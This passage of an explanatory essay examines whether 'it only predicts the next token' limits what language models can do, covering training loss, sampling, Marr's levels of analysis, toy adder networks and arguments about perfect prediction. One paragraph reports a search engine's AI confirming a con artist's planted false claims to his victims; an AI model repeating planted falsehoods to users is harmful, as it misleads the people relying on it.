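# "It only predicts the next token": what a training objective does and does not say about what a language model can do

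## The claim and the machine it describes

A large language model is a program that takes in text and returns, for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Engineers make one by adjusting billions of numbers until the program gives high probabilities to the words that actually came next in an enormous collection of writing. Most of the arithmetic done with those numbers is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers.

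People who doubt that language models are capable, or dangerous, have turned each of those facts into an argument. They say that a model "only predicts the next token" or that it is "only matrix multiplication". A token is the unit in which the model reads and writes text, and can be a word, part of a word, or a symbol. Both descriptions are roughly right, but there are problems with the word "only" and with the conclusions about ability that people draw from it.

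### The claims as people make them

In *The Hollow Heart of AI*, Gleb Lisikh (2025), a researcher and IT manager in Ontario, argues at length that language models cannot think and never will, whatever their size, because they only predict words. In a shorter version for the Western Standard, a Canadian news site, he calls them "supercharged autocomplete engines" and argues that scale cannot help because "their core trick — word prediction — never changes". He concludes that models "cannot deduce because their architecture doesn't implement logical inference".

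The argument depends on the second half of that sentence. "It predicts words" does not by itself imply "it cannot deduce". That step needs a further premise, a *bridging premise*, which most people who use the slogan leave out. Lisikh does supply one, that the model performs no logical inference. Whether he is right depends on what happens inside a trained network.

In the autumn of 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that the technology could kill everyone, and several writers replied by describing how the technology works. *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart—It’s That It’s Stupid* (Random Lengths News, 2026) says that AI "is not intelligent at all" and consists of models "rapidly generating statistical predictions based on data and engineering design". The article concludes that such systems are dangerous because they are stupid, so the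 premise does not always lead to reassurance. Its evidence is the case of a con artist who had claimed all over the internet to play for the San Francisco 49ers. When his victims checked with a search engine, its AI confirmed the story. This failure would count against the system whatever its engineers had trained it to do, but it shows only that the system can repeat a planted falsehood, not that it has no intelligence.

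Norman Lewis, in spiked's *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026), argues from computation in general rather than from next-token prediction. He says that even the most advanced models cannot "think" or "reason" as humans do. He would replace talk of an AI's "goals" with talk of the "success conditions" that engineers specify, and he objects to metaphors that "quietly aggrandise computation as human thought". This is sensible advice about wording. But Lewis also observes that no machine has demonstrated understanding or intention and then asserts that machines have neither, which does not follow. The phrase "as humans do" also leaves unclear what machines cannot do, since a chess program can beat humans without considering its moves as they do.

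Some writers go below token prediction and say that language models only do arithmetic. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) ask why a hard-nosed person should stop at "predicts tokens" rather than call the models "just number crunchers" that do linear algebra, and then set out to explain why no one is tempted to say this. But a columnist in TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* describes the systems as "overheating GPUs adding up ones and zeros" (GPUs are the chips that run the models) and denies that they can reason or have any mental model of the world. The pseudonymous essayist ephektikoi, in *The Silliness of Thinking LLM AI Is Conscious*, comes closest to the slogan's wording, saying that no mathematics on fragments of text produces thinking, "however elaborate the matrices".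 Briggs, in *Top 10 Reasons AI Will Never Become Superintelligence*, describes the machines at a still lower level, as "electronic switches", and concludes that they "will not take over the world".

The philosophers were wrong about the temptation, but their question is a good one. Anyone who says "it only predicts" rather than "it only multiplies" has chosen one level of description over a lower one, and should explain why.

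### Shanahan's careful version

Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London makes a similar-sounding but much more guarded claim in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He raises the objection that a model must be doing more than "just" next-token prediction if it solves reasoning problems absent from its training text. He replies that prediction is what the model does, as "an engineering fact", and finds it remarkable that prediction is "sufficient for solving previously unseen reasoning problems, even if unreliably". "Unreliably" described the models of 2022 and early 2023.

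Shanahan gives a small example of how prediction could be enough to solve a reasoning problem. If a prompt contains the lines "brink, brank -> brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy", then begins "crick, crack ->", the most likely continuation is "cruck". A model can't find that answer by pasting together old passages, because it depends on a rule about vowels that the prompt sets up. A good predictor has to pick up the rule. In the same way, the most likely continuation of a well-phrased reasoning problem is an attempt to solve it, and sometimes the attempt is correct. Shanahan adds that nothing guarantees this. Completing a pattern can produce an argument with the right form and a false conclusion.

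He does draw a negative conclusion about belief from "all it does is sequence prediction". He argues that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is to the south of Rwanda, and that a model with no access to the world cannot check its sentences against it. He treats reasoning as a harder case, since the validity of an inference does not depend on what its premises are about. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and drawing that conclusion requires no experience of squirgles.

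Readers took Shanahan for a reductionist anyway, and Grzankowski and his co-authors quote him as the spokesman for the "just a predictor" view. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he replied that he holds no such view. His subject was how people should use words like "belief" about machines so unlike themselves. He had also written that many tasks demanding intelligence "can be reduced to" next-token prediction, and he now preferred "cast as". The change matters because casting a task as prediction doesn't make it any easier.

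### From text to the next token

"Word prediction" is a simplification, because the model predicts tokens, which can be parts of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens before the model processes it. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name may take four or five.

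The model proper is a neural network, in effect a very long formula full of adjustable numbers, its *parameters* (engineers also say "weights"). One pass through the formula goes roughly as Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe it. Each token becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the vectors travel through a stack of layers. In every layer an operation named attention adds to each token's vector a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, with more weight on the relevant ones. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" can take up information from "class". Further matrix multiplications, with simple non-linear functions between them, then transform each vector separately. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function named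 softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of token $i$.

Given the text "The cup is on the", a model with an invented vocabulary of three tokens might assign them scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Next token | Score | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| table | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
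| floor | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| moon | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

The network outputs probabilities, and a few lines of ordinary code then choose a token using a method the engineers have picked. Greedy selection always takes the most probable token, here "table". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "floor" comes up about one time in four. The temperature setting divides all the scores before the softmax step. A value below 1 makes the top token more probable, and a value above 1 makes the probabilities more even, as the last two columns show. Nucleus sampling keeps only the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, that group includes "table" and "floor" but not "moon".

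In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) emphasizes this distinction between the probabilities a model has learned and the text a user gets from it. He attributes the familiar cautious "assistant voice" to low temperatures and long system prompts from the company that runs the product. A dull reply may therefore reflect these settings rather than the model itself.

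Once the code has chosen a token, it appends the token to the text and runs the whole pass again on the longer text. This is *autoregressive generation*, and it continues until the model produces a special token that marks the end. A chatbot adds an outer loop that alternates turns between the user and the model. Shanahan insists that the bare model is a function from a sequence of tokens to a list of probabilities, and that it does nothing until somebody builds a loop around it. The loop also makes everything the model has written part of the input to every later pass, so a model that writes out intermediate steps before its answer (a *chain of thought*) can use those steps to produce the answer.

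### How training sets the numbers

At the start the parameters are random and so, more or less, are the predictions. To improve them, engineers need a measure of how bad a prediction was. The standard one takes the probability $p$ that the model gave to the token that in fact came next, and charges

$$L = -\ln p.$$

The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if it gave it 0.01. Complete confidence in the right token gives a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so confident mistakes produce very large losses. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 on every token. The average over the tokens of a text is the *cross-entropy loss*. This is the *training objective* of the first stage, the quantity that training adjusts the network to reduce. Nobody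 has to mark the predictions by hand, because the text already contains the right answer at every position.

The adjustment method is called gradient descent. For each parameter, the training program uses calculus to find the slope of the loss, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. The program then moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

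The cup example shows one step. If the training text continues with "floor", to which the model gave a probability of 0.24, the loss is 1.41. For simplicity, we can treat the three scores themselves as the adjustable numbers. The slope for the right token is its probability minus 1, and the slope for each of the others is its probability, so the slopes are 0.67 for "table", −0.76 for "floor" and 0.09 for "moon". Subtracting these from the scores gives 1.33, 1.76 and −0.09. Running softmax again raises the probability of "floor" to 0.55 and lowers the loss to 0.60.

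In a real network, the scores depend on billions of parameters, and the program works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each one contributed to the error. Each step is also far smaller and averages over many passages, because the next passage may well have the cup on the table and push the parameters the other way. Otherwise the procedure is the same, and the program repeats it over trillions of words.

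*Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *Post-training* is all later training, including imitation of chosen answers and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

Grzankowski and colleagues use the second stage of training to answer the question of where to stop. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children played with it, the manufacturer reworked it for them with colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 is still a water displacer, even though people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never redesigned the basic product for that use. On this view, training for prediction turns a set of arithmetic operations into a predictor, and training for helpful answers likewise turns the predictor into something more. This seems a fair argument about what to call the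 machine, but it doesn't establish how good the answers are.

### An algorithm that nobody wrote

Engineers choose the vocabulary, the arrangement of the layers, the loss and the text, but they don't write down how to predict. The adjustments made during training produce the *learned algorithm*, meaning the representations and steps the trained network uses to compute its output. The loss depends only on the probability the network gave to each token that came next, not on how it computed that probability.

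Lisikh grants much of this. He writes that the weights replace hand-written if/then rules and are "learned statistically through language patterns", and he even calls the model's inner workings "impossible to reverse-engineer". If so, it is hard to see how he can know that they include no logical inference. Engineers did not program any in by hand, but the same is true of grammar, which the model learned.

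Shanahan points out that people can trust a theorem prover because its programmers made each step of the computation match a valid step of proof. To fully trust a language model's arguments, someone would have to examine the network's inner workings and find a mechanism of that kind. He leaves open whether the network has one.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring, from the fact that pretraining minimises prediction error, that a model only predicts tokens and therefore cannot reason. They do not claim that facts about the design are useless. Mathematicians have proved limits on what a network of this type can compute under given constraints, and those limits hold before anyone trains it. But the design leaves much undecided. Grzankowski and his co-authors imagine two models, one trained on questions about baseball and the other on baking. Both predict the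 next token by multiplying matrices, but only one can explain how to whisk an egg. This raises the question of how much anyone can infer about a learned algorithm from only the objective that shaped it or the arithmetic that carries it out.

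## Marr's three levels and where a training objective belongs

Neuroscientists faced much the same question about the brain in the 1970s. They had learned to record from single nerve cells and had found, for example, cells in a frog's eye that respond to a small dark disc moving like a fly. Many expected to explain the whole brain this way. David Marr, a British neuroscientist who moved to the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT, at first shared that hope but later gave it up. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) imagines that someone finds the "grandmother cell", which fires only when one's grandmother comes into view. We would know that the cell exists, but not why it exists or how the brain builds it out of simpler cells, and we couldn't program a computer to do the same job.

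Marr concluded that anyone who wants to understand a machine that processes information has to explain it at three levels.

### The cash register

Marr's example is the cash register at a supermarket checkout. The *computational level* covers what problem the machine solves and why that is the right problem. The register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. As Marr states them, these rules don't quite define addition, though he calls it a theorem that they do. A register with three dials that rolls over from 999 to 000 also obeys all four. The example still illustrates this level of explanation, which leaves out how the machine works.

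The *algorithmic level* describes how the machine represents numbers and which steps it uses to get from input to output. Most cash registers use decimal digits, add the rightmost column first, and carry when the sum passes 9. The *implementational level* describes how physical parts, such as gears or transistors, carry out those steps.

Many algorithms can solve the same problem. To add 7 and 6, a decimal register writes 3 and carries 1. A computer chip can do the sum in binary, as 111 + 110 = 1101. A Roman clerk could pool the symbols of VII and VI to get VVIII, then trade the two Vs for an X, without using columns. A small child can start at seven and count up six. They all get thirteen, and the theory of addition doesn't favour any of these methods. The choice matters for other purposes, though. Marr points out that decimal numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten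 and hard to see whether it is a power of two, while binary numerals do the reverse.

The same algorithm can also be implemented in many ways. A child who adds columns on paper from right to left may be following the same steps as the transistors in the cash register. Marr also gives the example of a method for playing tic-tac-toe that cannot lose. Many people had programmed it on ordinary computers, and two engineers built a machine that ran it out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set.

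Marr thought the computational level was the most important and the most neglected. He wrote that studying perception through neurons alone is "like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers". Aerodynamics explains why feathers and wings have the shapes they do, but nobody can learn aerodynamics from feathers alone. Calling a language model "only matrix multiplication" has the same limitation, because it describes only the implementation. "It only predicts the next token" seems a better start, because it sounds like a statement of the problem. But it doesn't tell us which method the model uses, just as the same aerodynamics applies to a hovering hummingbird and a soaring albatross.

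Marr also answered an older argument of the same type. Critics doubted that a computer could do what a brain does, because the brain works in parallel while a computer works serially, one step after another. Marr replied that this difference belongs to the algorithmic level. A programmer can rewrite any parallel program as a serial one, so the difference gives no reason to think a computer couldn't perform the same tasks, though it might take far longer.

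### Where researchers put the training objective

People design a cash register by deciding what it should compute, then choosing the algorithm and the parts. For a language model, they write a loss function, and gradient descent finds the parameters. The resulting models have abilities and habits that people fail to predict from the objective, the training data and the architecture alone. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes why this is easy to overlook: we are tempted to think we should know what problem a model solves because we specified it. Researchers who apply Marr's levels to such systems disagree about whether the loss function is a computational-level description of the trained network.

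*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) puts the training objective at the computational level. The inside of a trained network is hard to read, but its engineers defined the objective explicitly, so an investigator can reason from it to how the model will probably behave, as a biologist reasons from the pressures that shaped an animal. This approach has correctly predicted some of the mistakes that models make. Ku and colleagues leave the model's internal steps to the algorithmic level rather than trying to derive them from the objective. They propose studying those steps with methods that psychologists use on people, such as analysing patterns of error and judgments of similarity.

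Earlier, *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) applied the levels to the process of training. One of its examples is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. DQN's goal, to choose the actions that earn the most reward, is at the computational level. Its learning rule, Q-learning, is at the algorithmic level. Q-learning estimates how much reward each action will lead to and corrects those estimates with experience. The neural network and the optimizer that adjusts it are at the implementation level. This scheme has no separate place for whatever the network has learned about the game.

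Marr's levels help to sort out arguments. Critics complained that DQN doesn't know what a "paddle" or a "ball" is in the game Breakout. Hamrick and Mohamed point out that this could mean the goal was wrong, because it rewarded points and not the discovery of objects, or that this type of network is a poor way to represent objects. The two complaints need different replies. They also note that an analyst can apply all three levels to a single component, such as the part of DQN that processes the image.

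Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, apply the levels to the trained network instead. They call the analysis of training "orthogonal" to what the network represents and which algorithm it has learned. They warn that, without a way to interpret the network's internals, an analyst can give only trivial answers, such as that the representations are "the vectors" and the algorithm is "the forward pass" (one run of the arithmetic from input to output). Those answers are true of any network of this type, whatever it has learned.

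In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012), Poggio, who worked out the original scheme with Marr, proposed adding learning above the computational level and evolution above that. He observed that engineers who know how to make a machine learn a task can reproduce the ability without understanding which algorithm the machine ends up using. That is a fair description of language models, although Poggio calls deep learning networks "likely to be just a distraction" in the same report.

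Poggio printed comments from two colleagues who disagreed with him. Joel Leibo couldn't see how anyone could give a complete description of a complex system at a "learning" level. Keith Nishihara suggested that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms, and so should have its own three levels alongside those of the visual system.

Nishihara's suggestion seems the best way to handle language models, because there are two systems to describe, the training process and the trained network. The training process has the problem of lowering the cross-entropy loss, and its algorithm is gradient descent, which runs on chips. The trained network is used after training has stopped and no longer computes a loss. Its algorithm is whatever procedure its parameters now specify. The objective belongs at the computational level of the training process. As a description of the trained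 network, it is a hypothesis, and often a good one, since a network trained towards a goal will probably come close to that goal on text like its training text.

Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, agrees that next-token prediction belongs at the computational level, and he thinks people understand the implementation well too. He argues that the debate lacks an account of the algorithmic level, because the objective constrains what training can produce but doesn't describe the resulting system. He compares the usual shorthand for language models to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why the river carved the landscape it did.

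Anyone who has a network's parameters has every multiplication it performs, in order, so in a sense the algorithmic level is already available. But people lack a description of those steps in terms they could use, such as "it adds the units first and then carries". Kelly reports that interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside networks, have such descriptions for only fragments of the models they study.

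These proposals mostly treat the data as background, but "predict the next token" isn't a complete statement of a problem without it. The task requires addition if the data is a file of sums, and French if the file is in French. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) takes the data into account by explaining what networks do, at the computational level, partly in terms of the symbolic systems they learn to approximate, such as natural language, computer code and mathematics. A network might approximate one of these systems very closely through a mechanism that contains nothing like a symbol.

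### A small adder, described in five ways

This section distinguishes between the training objective, the training data, the input-output function, the learned algorithm and the hardware operations. A network small enough to work through by hand shows how they differ.

Suppose the training text consists of lines such as "4+3=7", where both numbers are digits from 0 to 4. There are 25 such sums, all with single-digit answers. We leave one sum, 3+4, out of the training text. The network takes the two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and gives each of the ten digits a probability of being the next token after the equals sign. The objective is the usual cross-entropy loss on that token.

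This network has only two adjustable numbers, $w_1$ and $w_2$. It first computes

$$x = w_1 a + w_2 b$$

and then gives each digit $k$ the score

$$s_k = 10kx - 5k^2,$$

which softmax turns into probabilities. The score is highest for the digit closest to $x$, because it equals $5x^2 - 5(x-k)^2$ and the first term is the same for every digit.

We start both weights at 0.5 and train on 4+3. The network computes $x = 3.5$ and splits nearly all its probability between 3 and 4, although the right answer is 7. The slope of the loss with respect to $x$ works out as ten times the gap between the average predicted digit and the right one, so it is 10 × (3.5 − 7) = −35. Multiplying by $a$ gives the slope for $w_1$, −140, and multiplying by $b$ gives the slope for $w_2$, −105. If each adjustment is a thousandth of the slope, the weights rise to 0.64 and 0.605, and $x$ rises to about 4.4. After many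 passes through the 24 sums, both weights settle at very nearly 1. Then $x$ is just $a + b$, and the network gives the right digit a probability of about 0.99. It gets 3+4 right as well, though that sum never appeared in training. (The formula for $x$ already contained a plus sign, so this network had a head start.)

Another network has the same objective and the same 24 training lines. Its table of 250 adjustable scores has a row of ten for each pair of numbers, and every score starts at zero. The network only looks up the row for its input pair and applies softmax. Engineers would implement even this lookup as a matrix multiplication, using an input vector with a 1 in the position of the right row and 0 everywhere else. Training raises the right score in 24 of the rows until the loss is as low as the adding network's. The table network then outputs 7 for 4+3, but it gives every digit a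 probability of 0.1 for 3+4, because training never changed that row. Shoppers expect the order of the goods to make no difference to the total, and only the adding network meets that expectation.

So the same objective and data have led to different input-output functions. If we put 3+4 back into the training text, the two networks give practically the same probabilities for all 25 sums, although one still adds and the other still looks up the answer.

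The input-output function also covers inputs outside the training text. If we give the adding network 7 and 6, the learned algorithm correctly computes $x = 13$, but the network then outputs 9, the closest digit it has, because it can output only one digit per step.

| | In the small adders | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Cross-entropy loss on the digit after "=" | Cross-entropy loss on the next token, during pretraining |
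| Training data | 24 or 25 lines of sums | Trillions of words of text |
| Input-output function | Probabilities of ten digits for each pair of numbers | Probabilities of all tokens for each possible text |
| Learned algorithm | Add and pick the closest digit, or look up a row | Mostly unknown |
| Hardware operations | At most a few hundred steps of arithmetic | Billions of steps of arithmetic per token, mostly in matrix multiplications |

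We could also change only the data. If each line gave the larger of the two numbers instead of their sum, the table network would learn to compare numbers. Its objective and hardware operations would stay the same.

### Three senses of "predicts the next token"

The slogan can refer to what training rewarded, to the form of the output, or to the procedure inside the network. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026), which is about uncertainty in models' reasoning, gives separate formal definitions of the output and the objective. On the output side, a language model gives a probability for the next token given the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

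$$p(x_1, \dots, x_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1}).$$

The objective is to make these probabilities as high as possible over all the training texts, which in practice means minimising the cross-entropy loss.

In the *output sense*, "it predicts the next token" is true of language models, but also of many other things. A network with random parameters fits the definition before any training. So would a pocket calculator modified to show its answer one digit at a time and attach a probability of 1 to each digit. The equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any process that produces text, including a human writer, so it puts no limit on how good the text can be. Grzankowski and colleagues remark that users wouldn't be satisfied with just any next token. Someone who asks for a joke wants tokens that make up a joke, and a model can predict the next token in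 the output sense whether or not it can produce those tokens.

In the *training sense*, the slogan means that the model was trained to assign high probability to the token that came next. This is true of pretraining. It is a less complete description of current models, which are also trained with reinforcement learning, but it is still a reasonable summary of where most of a model's knowledge of language came from.

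In the *procedure sense*, the slogan is a claim about the learned algorithm, but it is hard to say what the claim is, because "predicting" names a result. Two people can both predict rain, one from pressure readings and the other from an aching knee. People who use the slogan this way usually seem to have a particular procedure in mind, such as recalling which words tended to follow similar words in the training text. That would make a language model something like the table network. This hypothesis is reasonable and may well be right about some models on some tasks. But the adding network and the table network both predict the next token in the output sense and the training sense, so the truth of the slogan in those senses can't show which kind of procedure a model uses.

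Lisikh's argument depends on next-token prediction being the model's procedure, but his evidence concerns its output and training. He is right that newer and larger models still produce probabilities for one token at a time, but whether a model can deduce depends on how it computes those probabilities. Shanahan's "engineering fact" covers only the output and the training.

Enthusiasts can make a similar mistake. Some researchers use language models to study how people process sentences. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics of this work, reports an objection from Resnik and from Nair and Phillips that a model may match human behaviour at the computational level and still use a different algorithm on a different implementation. The reply expresses more confidence than these critics that the levels will correspond, but it agrees that researchers must be explicit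 about which level they are explaining and what evidence would bear on it. The same requirement applies to people who say that a model can't reason.

### How the levels constrain one another

Facts about one level can be evidence about another. Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". Wiring is easier to add in a brain, where it grows in three dimensions, than on a conventional chip, so a highly parallel algorithm may suit a brain and be a poor choice for a computer. Marr also used behaviour as evidence about algorithms. He and Poggio devised two algorithms for combining the images from the two eyes, both based on the same theory of the problem. Experiments on human vision counted against the first and in favour of the second. Such experiments can distinguish between algorithms because different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits.

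In *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, Love (2015) goes further and doubts that scientists can successfully build or test a theory at one level alone. He especially criticizes computational-level theories that treat human behaviour as the best solution to some problem. When data contradict such a theory, the theorist can change the assumptions about the environment or the goal until the theory fits. Love prefers to start from the algorithmic level, because scientists can compare a proposed algorithm with both behaviour and the brain.

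His example is how people learn categories. Psychologists had argued for decades over whether people store individual examples or a more abstract prototype, partly because both theories fitted the choices that people made. Love and his colleagues compared the changing internal states of a model of each theory with brain activity during a category-learning task, and the model that stored examples matched the activity better. Love also wonders whether Marr's levels have outlived their usefulness, though he allows that they may still make researchers aware of what they are claiming and which data are relevant. Ku and colleagues note that neural networks in particular blur the line between algorithm and implementation.

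Although the objective and the algorithm belong to different levels, people can still argue from one to the other, so the difference in levels does not by itself answer the slogan. An objective makes some algorithms more likely than others, an architecture excludes some altogether, and a model's mistakes are evidence about which algorithm it uses. Someone who knew the design of the adding network could rule out the lookup table without running the network, because that design has nowhere to store two dozen separate answers.

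But Love's complaint about computational-level theories also applies to the slogan, because far too many algorithms are compatible with "it was trained to predict the next token" alone. To argue from the objective that a model can't do something, one also needs a premise about its architecture, data or behaviour. Such a premise was easy to find when there were two adjustable numbers. A language model with billions of parameters has room for enormous tables, general procedures such as addition, and mixtures of the two, so someone has to test which it uses on a given task.

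## What perfect prediction would require

No real language model reaches the lowest possible loss, but we can work out exactly what one that did would be like. Both sides of the debate over whether prediction limits a model rely on assumptions about that ideal model.

### The lowest possible loss

Suppose that three tokens can follow a certain piece of text, with true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that a model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Half the time the first token comes next, and the model's loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.511. Weighting the loss on each token by how often that token comes gives the expected loss:

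$$0.5 \times 0.511 + 0.3 \times 1.204 + 0.2 \times 2.303 \approx 1.077.$$

The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one. A model that gave the true probabilities would have an expected loss of about 1.030 nats. This is the *entropy* of the next token, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The remaining 0.047 nats are the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of the model from the true distribution, which is the extra loss that comes from having the wrong probabilities. For true probabilities $p_i$ and model probabilities $q_i$,

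$$-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i + \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Training can't change the entropy, which depends only on the text. It can only reduce the divergence, and the divergence can't fall below zero, because $\ln x$ is never more than $x - 1$:

$$-\sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i} = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i} \le \sum_i p_i \left(\frac{q_i}{p_i} - 1\right) = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

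The two sides are equal only when $q_i = p_i$ for every token. So the loss reaches its minimum only at the true probabilities.

A perfect predictor in this sense would often fail to guess the next word, but it would have exactly the right amount of confidence. A model that gave the three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 would have the same most likely token as the true distribution, but its expected loss would be 1.55 nats, much higher than that of the less confident model.

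*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that the same equation holds for whole documents: the average loss per token times the document's length equals the entropy of the true distribution over documents plus the model's divergence from it. A model with perfect next-token probabilities would therefore produce complete proofs, letters and programs with the same probabilities as the true distribution.

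It is less obvious what the "true" probabilities are. The mathematical treatment *Large Language Models* (2026) suggests defining them by all the text that now exists on Earth, online or on paper. Taken literally, this would mean that the perfect predictor had memorized all of that text, since most long passages occur only once and so have only one next token. The lookup table for sums reached its minimum this way. Predicting text shows ability only if the text is new to the model, so the interesting target is the probabilities for text that people haven't written yet or that the engineers have held back from training.

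### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Many people assume that a model trained on human writing can't become more capable than the humans who wrote it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for many years, attacks this assumption. The argument of Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors not Imitators*, goes roughly as follows:

1. The loss on new text reaches its minimum only at the true probabilities.
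2. Some text records the result of a difficult process, and a model can't give the true probabilities without some way of working out that result.
3. Working out the result can be harder than writing the text was.
4. So a model that is already as capable as the writers can still lower its loss by becoming more capable.

His clearest example is a list of hashes, each followed by its plaintext. A hash function scrambles any text into a string of fixed length. It is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse a good one. To write a line of the list, a person picks a word, has a computer calculate its hash, and puts the hash first. A model predicting the line has to work out the word from the hash. If the person picked the word at random from a million candidates, a model that can't do this will have an average loss of at least ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, per word, while one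 that can will have a loss near zero. A computer could find the word by hashing all million candidates and comparing the results. With long random passwords, the same search would be hopeless, although writing the line would be as easy as before.

Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 and write "8051 = 83 × 97", but a model that has read only "8051 =" has to find the factors to predict what comes next. Cao and Vempala use this example to distinguish generating a document from completing one. A program can generate such lines efficiently by choosing the primes first, but computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can factor large numbers. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) also cites a proof by Lin and colleagues that computing some next tokens takes more than a polynomial amount of computation.

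These cases show that predicting text can be harder than writing it, and that a model can be unable to reach the minimum loss. Yudkowsky doesn't expect any GPT to factor large numbers. Hashes and factors are also peculiar cases, because there is almost no partial success between guessing and getting the whole answer right.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Kolter and Wilson, 2026) makes the same point with less reliance on impossible feats, by considering predictors with limited computing power. It separates the structure that such a predictor can learn, called *epiplexity*, from the part that looks random to it because it can't do the necessary calculation in time. The output of a pseudorandom number generator, a short program whose numbers look random, belongs to the unpredictable part. Unlike in classical information theory, the order of the data matters, since it is easy to predict a hash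 from the word before it but hard to predict a word from its hash. The paper also argues that a model trained to predict data can end up with a more complex program than the process that generated the data. This supports the third step of Yudkowsky's argument in the case of predictors that could actually exist.

*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives an example closer to ordinary writing. A student asks a physics professor a question, the professor thinks in silence, and a transcript records the answer. To predict an answer the first time it appears, a model would have to predict how the professor interprets the question, what they know and how they apply it. According to the website, a model that could do this would have to reason about new physics at least as well as the professor.

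This seems right for a model that regularly gave high probability to the substance of new answers. But a low average loss on interviews wouldn't show that a model could do that, because most of the tokens in an answer are grammar and stock phrases. The model is also given the professor's actual words up to each point, so if the answer begins "No, because momentum is conserved", the professor has already done much of the physics. The difficult part must affect the loss somewhere, but perhaps on only one or two tokens. Even a perfect predictor might not predict those with confidence if the transcript doesn't show which of two theories the professor favours.

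A perfect predictor also would not always write the best answer it could work out. Suppose that one pupil in ten writes 54 as the answer to 7 × 8. The true probabilities include that error, so a perfect predictor would have to represent both the right answer and how often pupils miss it. Code that sampled from its probabilities would then write 54 one time in ten. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who can play a person's mistakes without being prone to them. A reader of his essay objected that a model trained only on human chess games would learn to play as humans do, however well it understood them, and would lose to Stockfish, a chess program built to win. Another reader replied that order matters here too. If the records gave the winner before the moves, a user could start a new record with "White wins" and the most likely continuation would be better play. Neither reader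 had tested this. But the exchange shows that "no ceiling" applies to the ability prediction can require, and that getting the predictor to use that ability is a further problem.

Yudkowsky also wrote that a GPT's training task is harder than being a human, and called this a "naked mathematical truth". Commenters pointed out that tasks can't be ranked by difficulty without saying how well they have to be done. Perfectly predicting the signals from one's own retina would also be unlimitedly difficult, but people get by with predicting them moderately well. Yudkowsky agreed that the general comparison would be false. He said he had meant only to answer the claim that imitation stops at the level of the people imitated, and his argument does refute that claim.

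### What a simple predictor can learn from worked steps

Even if the objective sets no limit on what a model can learn, a next-token predictor might be poorly suited to learning hard things. Eran Malach of Harvard tested this mathematically with predictors far simpler than any commercial model. They are linear, meaning they score each possible next token by a weighted sum of the earlier tokens, then choose the token with the highest score.

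A linear predictor can't even compute "exclusive or" in one step. This function takes two bits, $a$ and $b$, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose the predictor outputs 1 when a weighted sum is above zero. The sum must be at most zero when both bits are 0, and changing either bit alone to 1 must raise it above zero, so both weights must be positive. Changing both bits to 1 then raises the sum even further, so the predictor outputs 1 when it should output 0.

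The problem disappears if the predictor can write down one intermediate token, $c$:

- $c$ is 1 if $a + b - 1.5$ is above zero, which happens only when both bits are 1.
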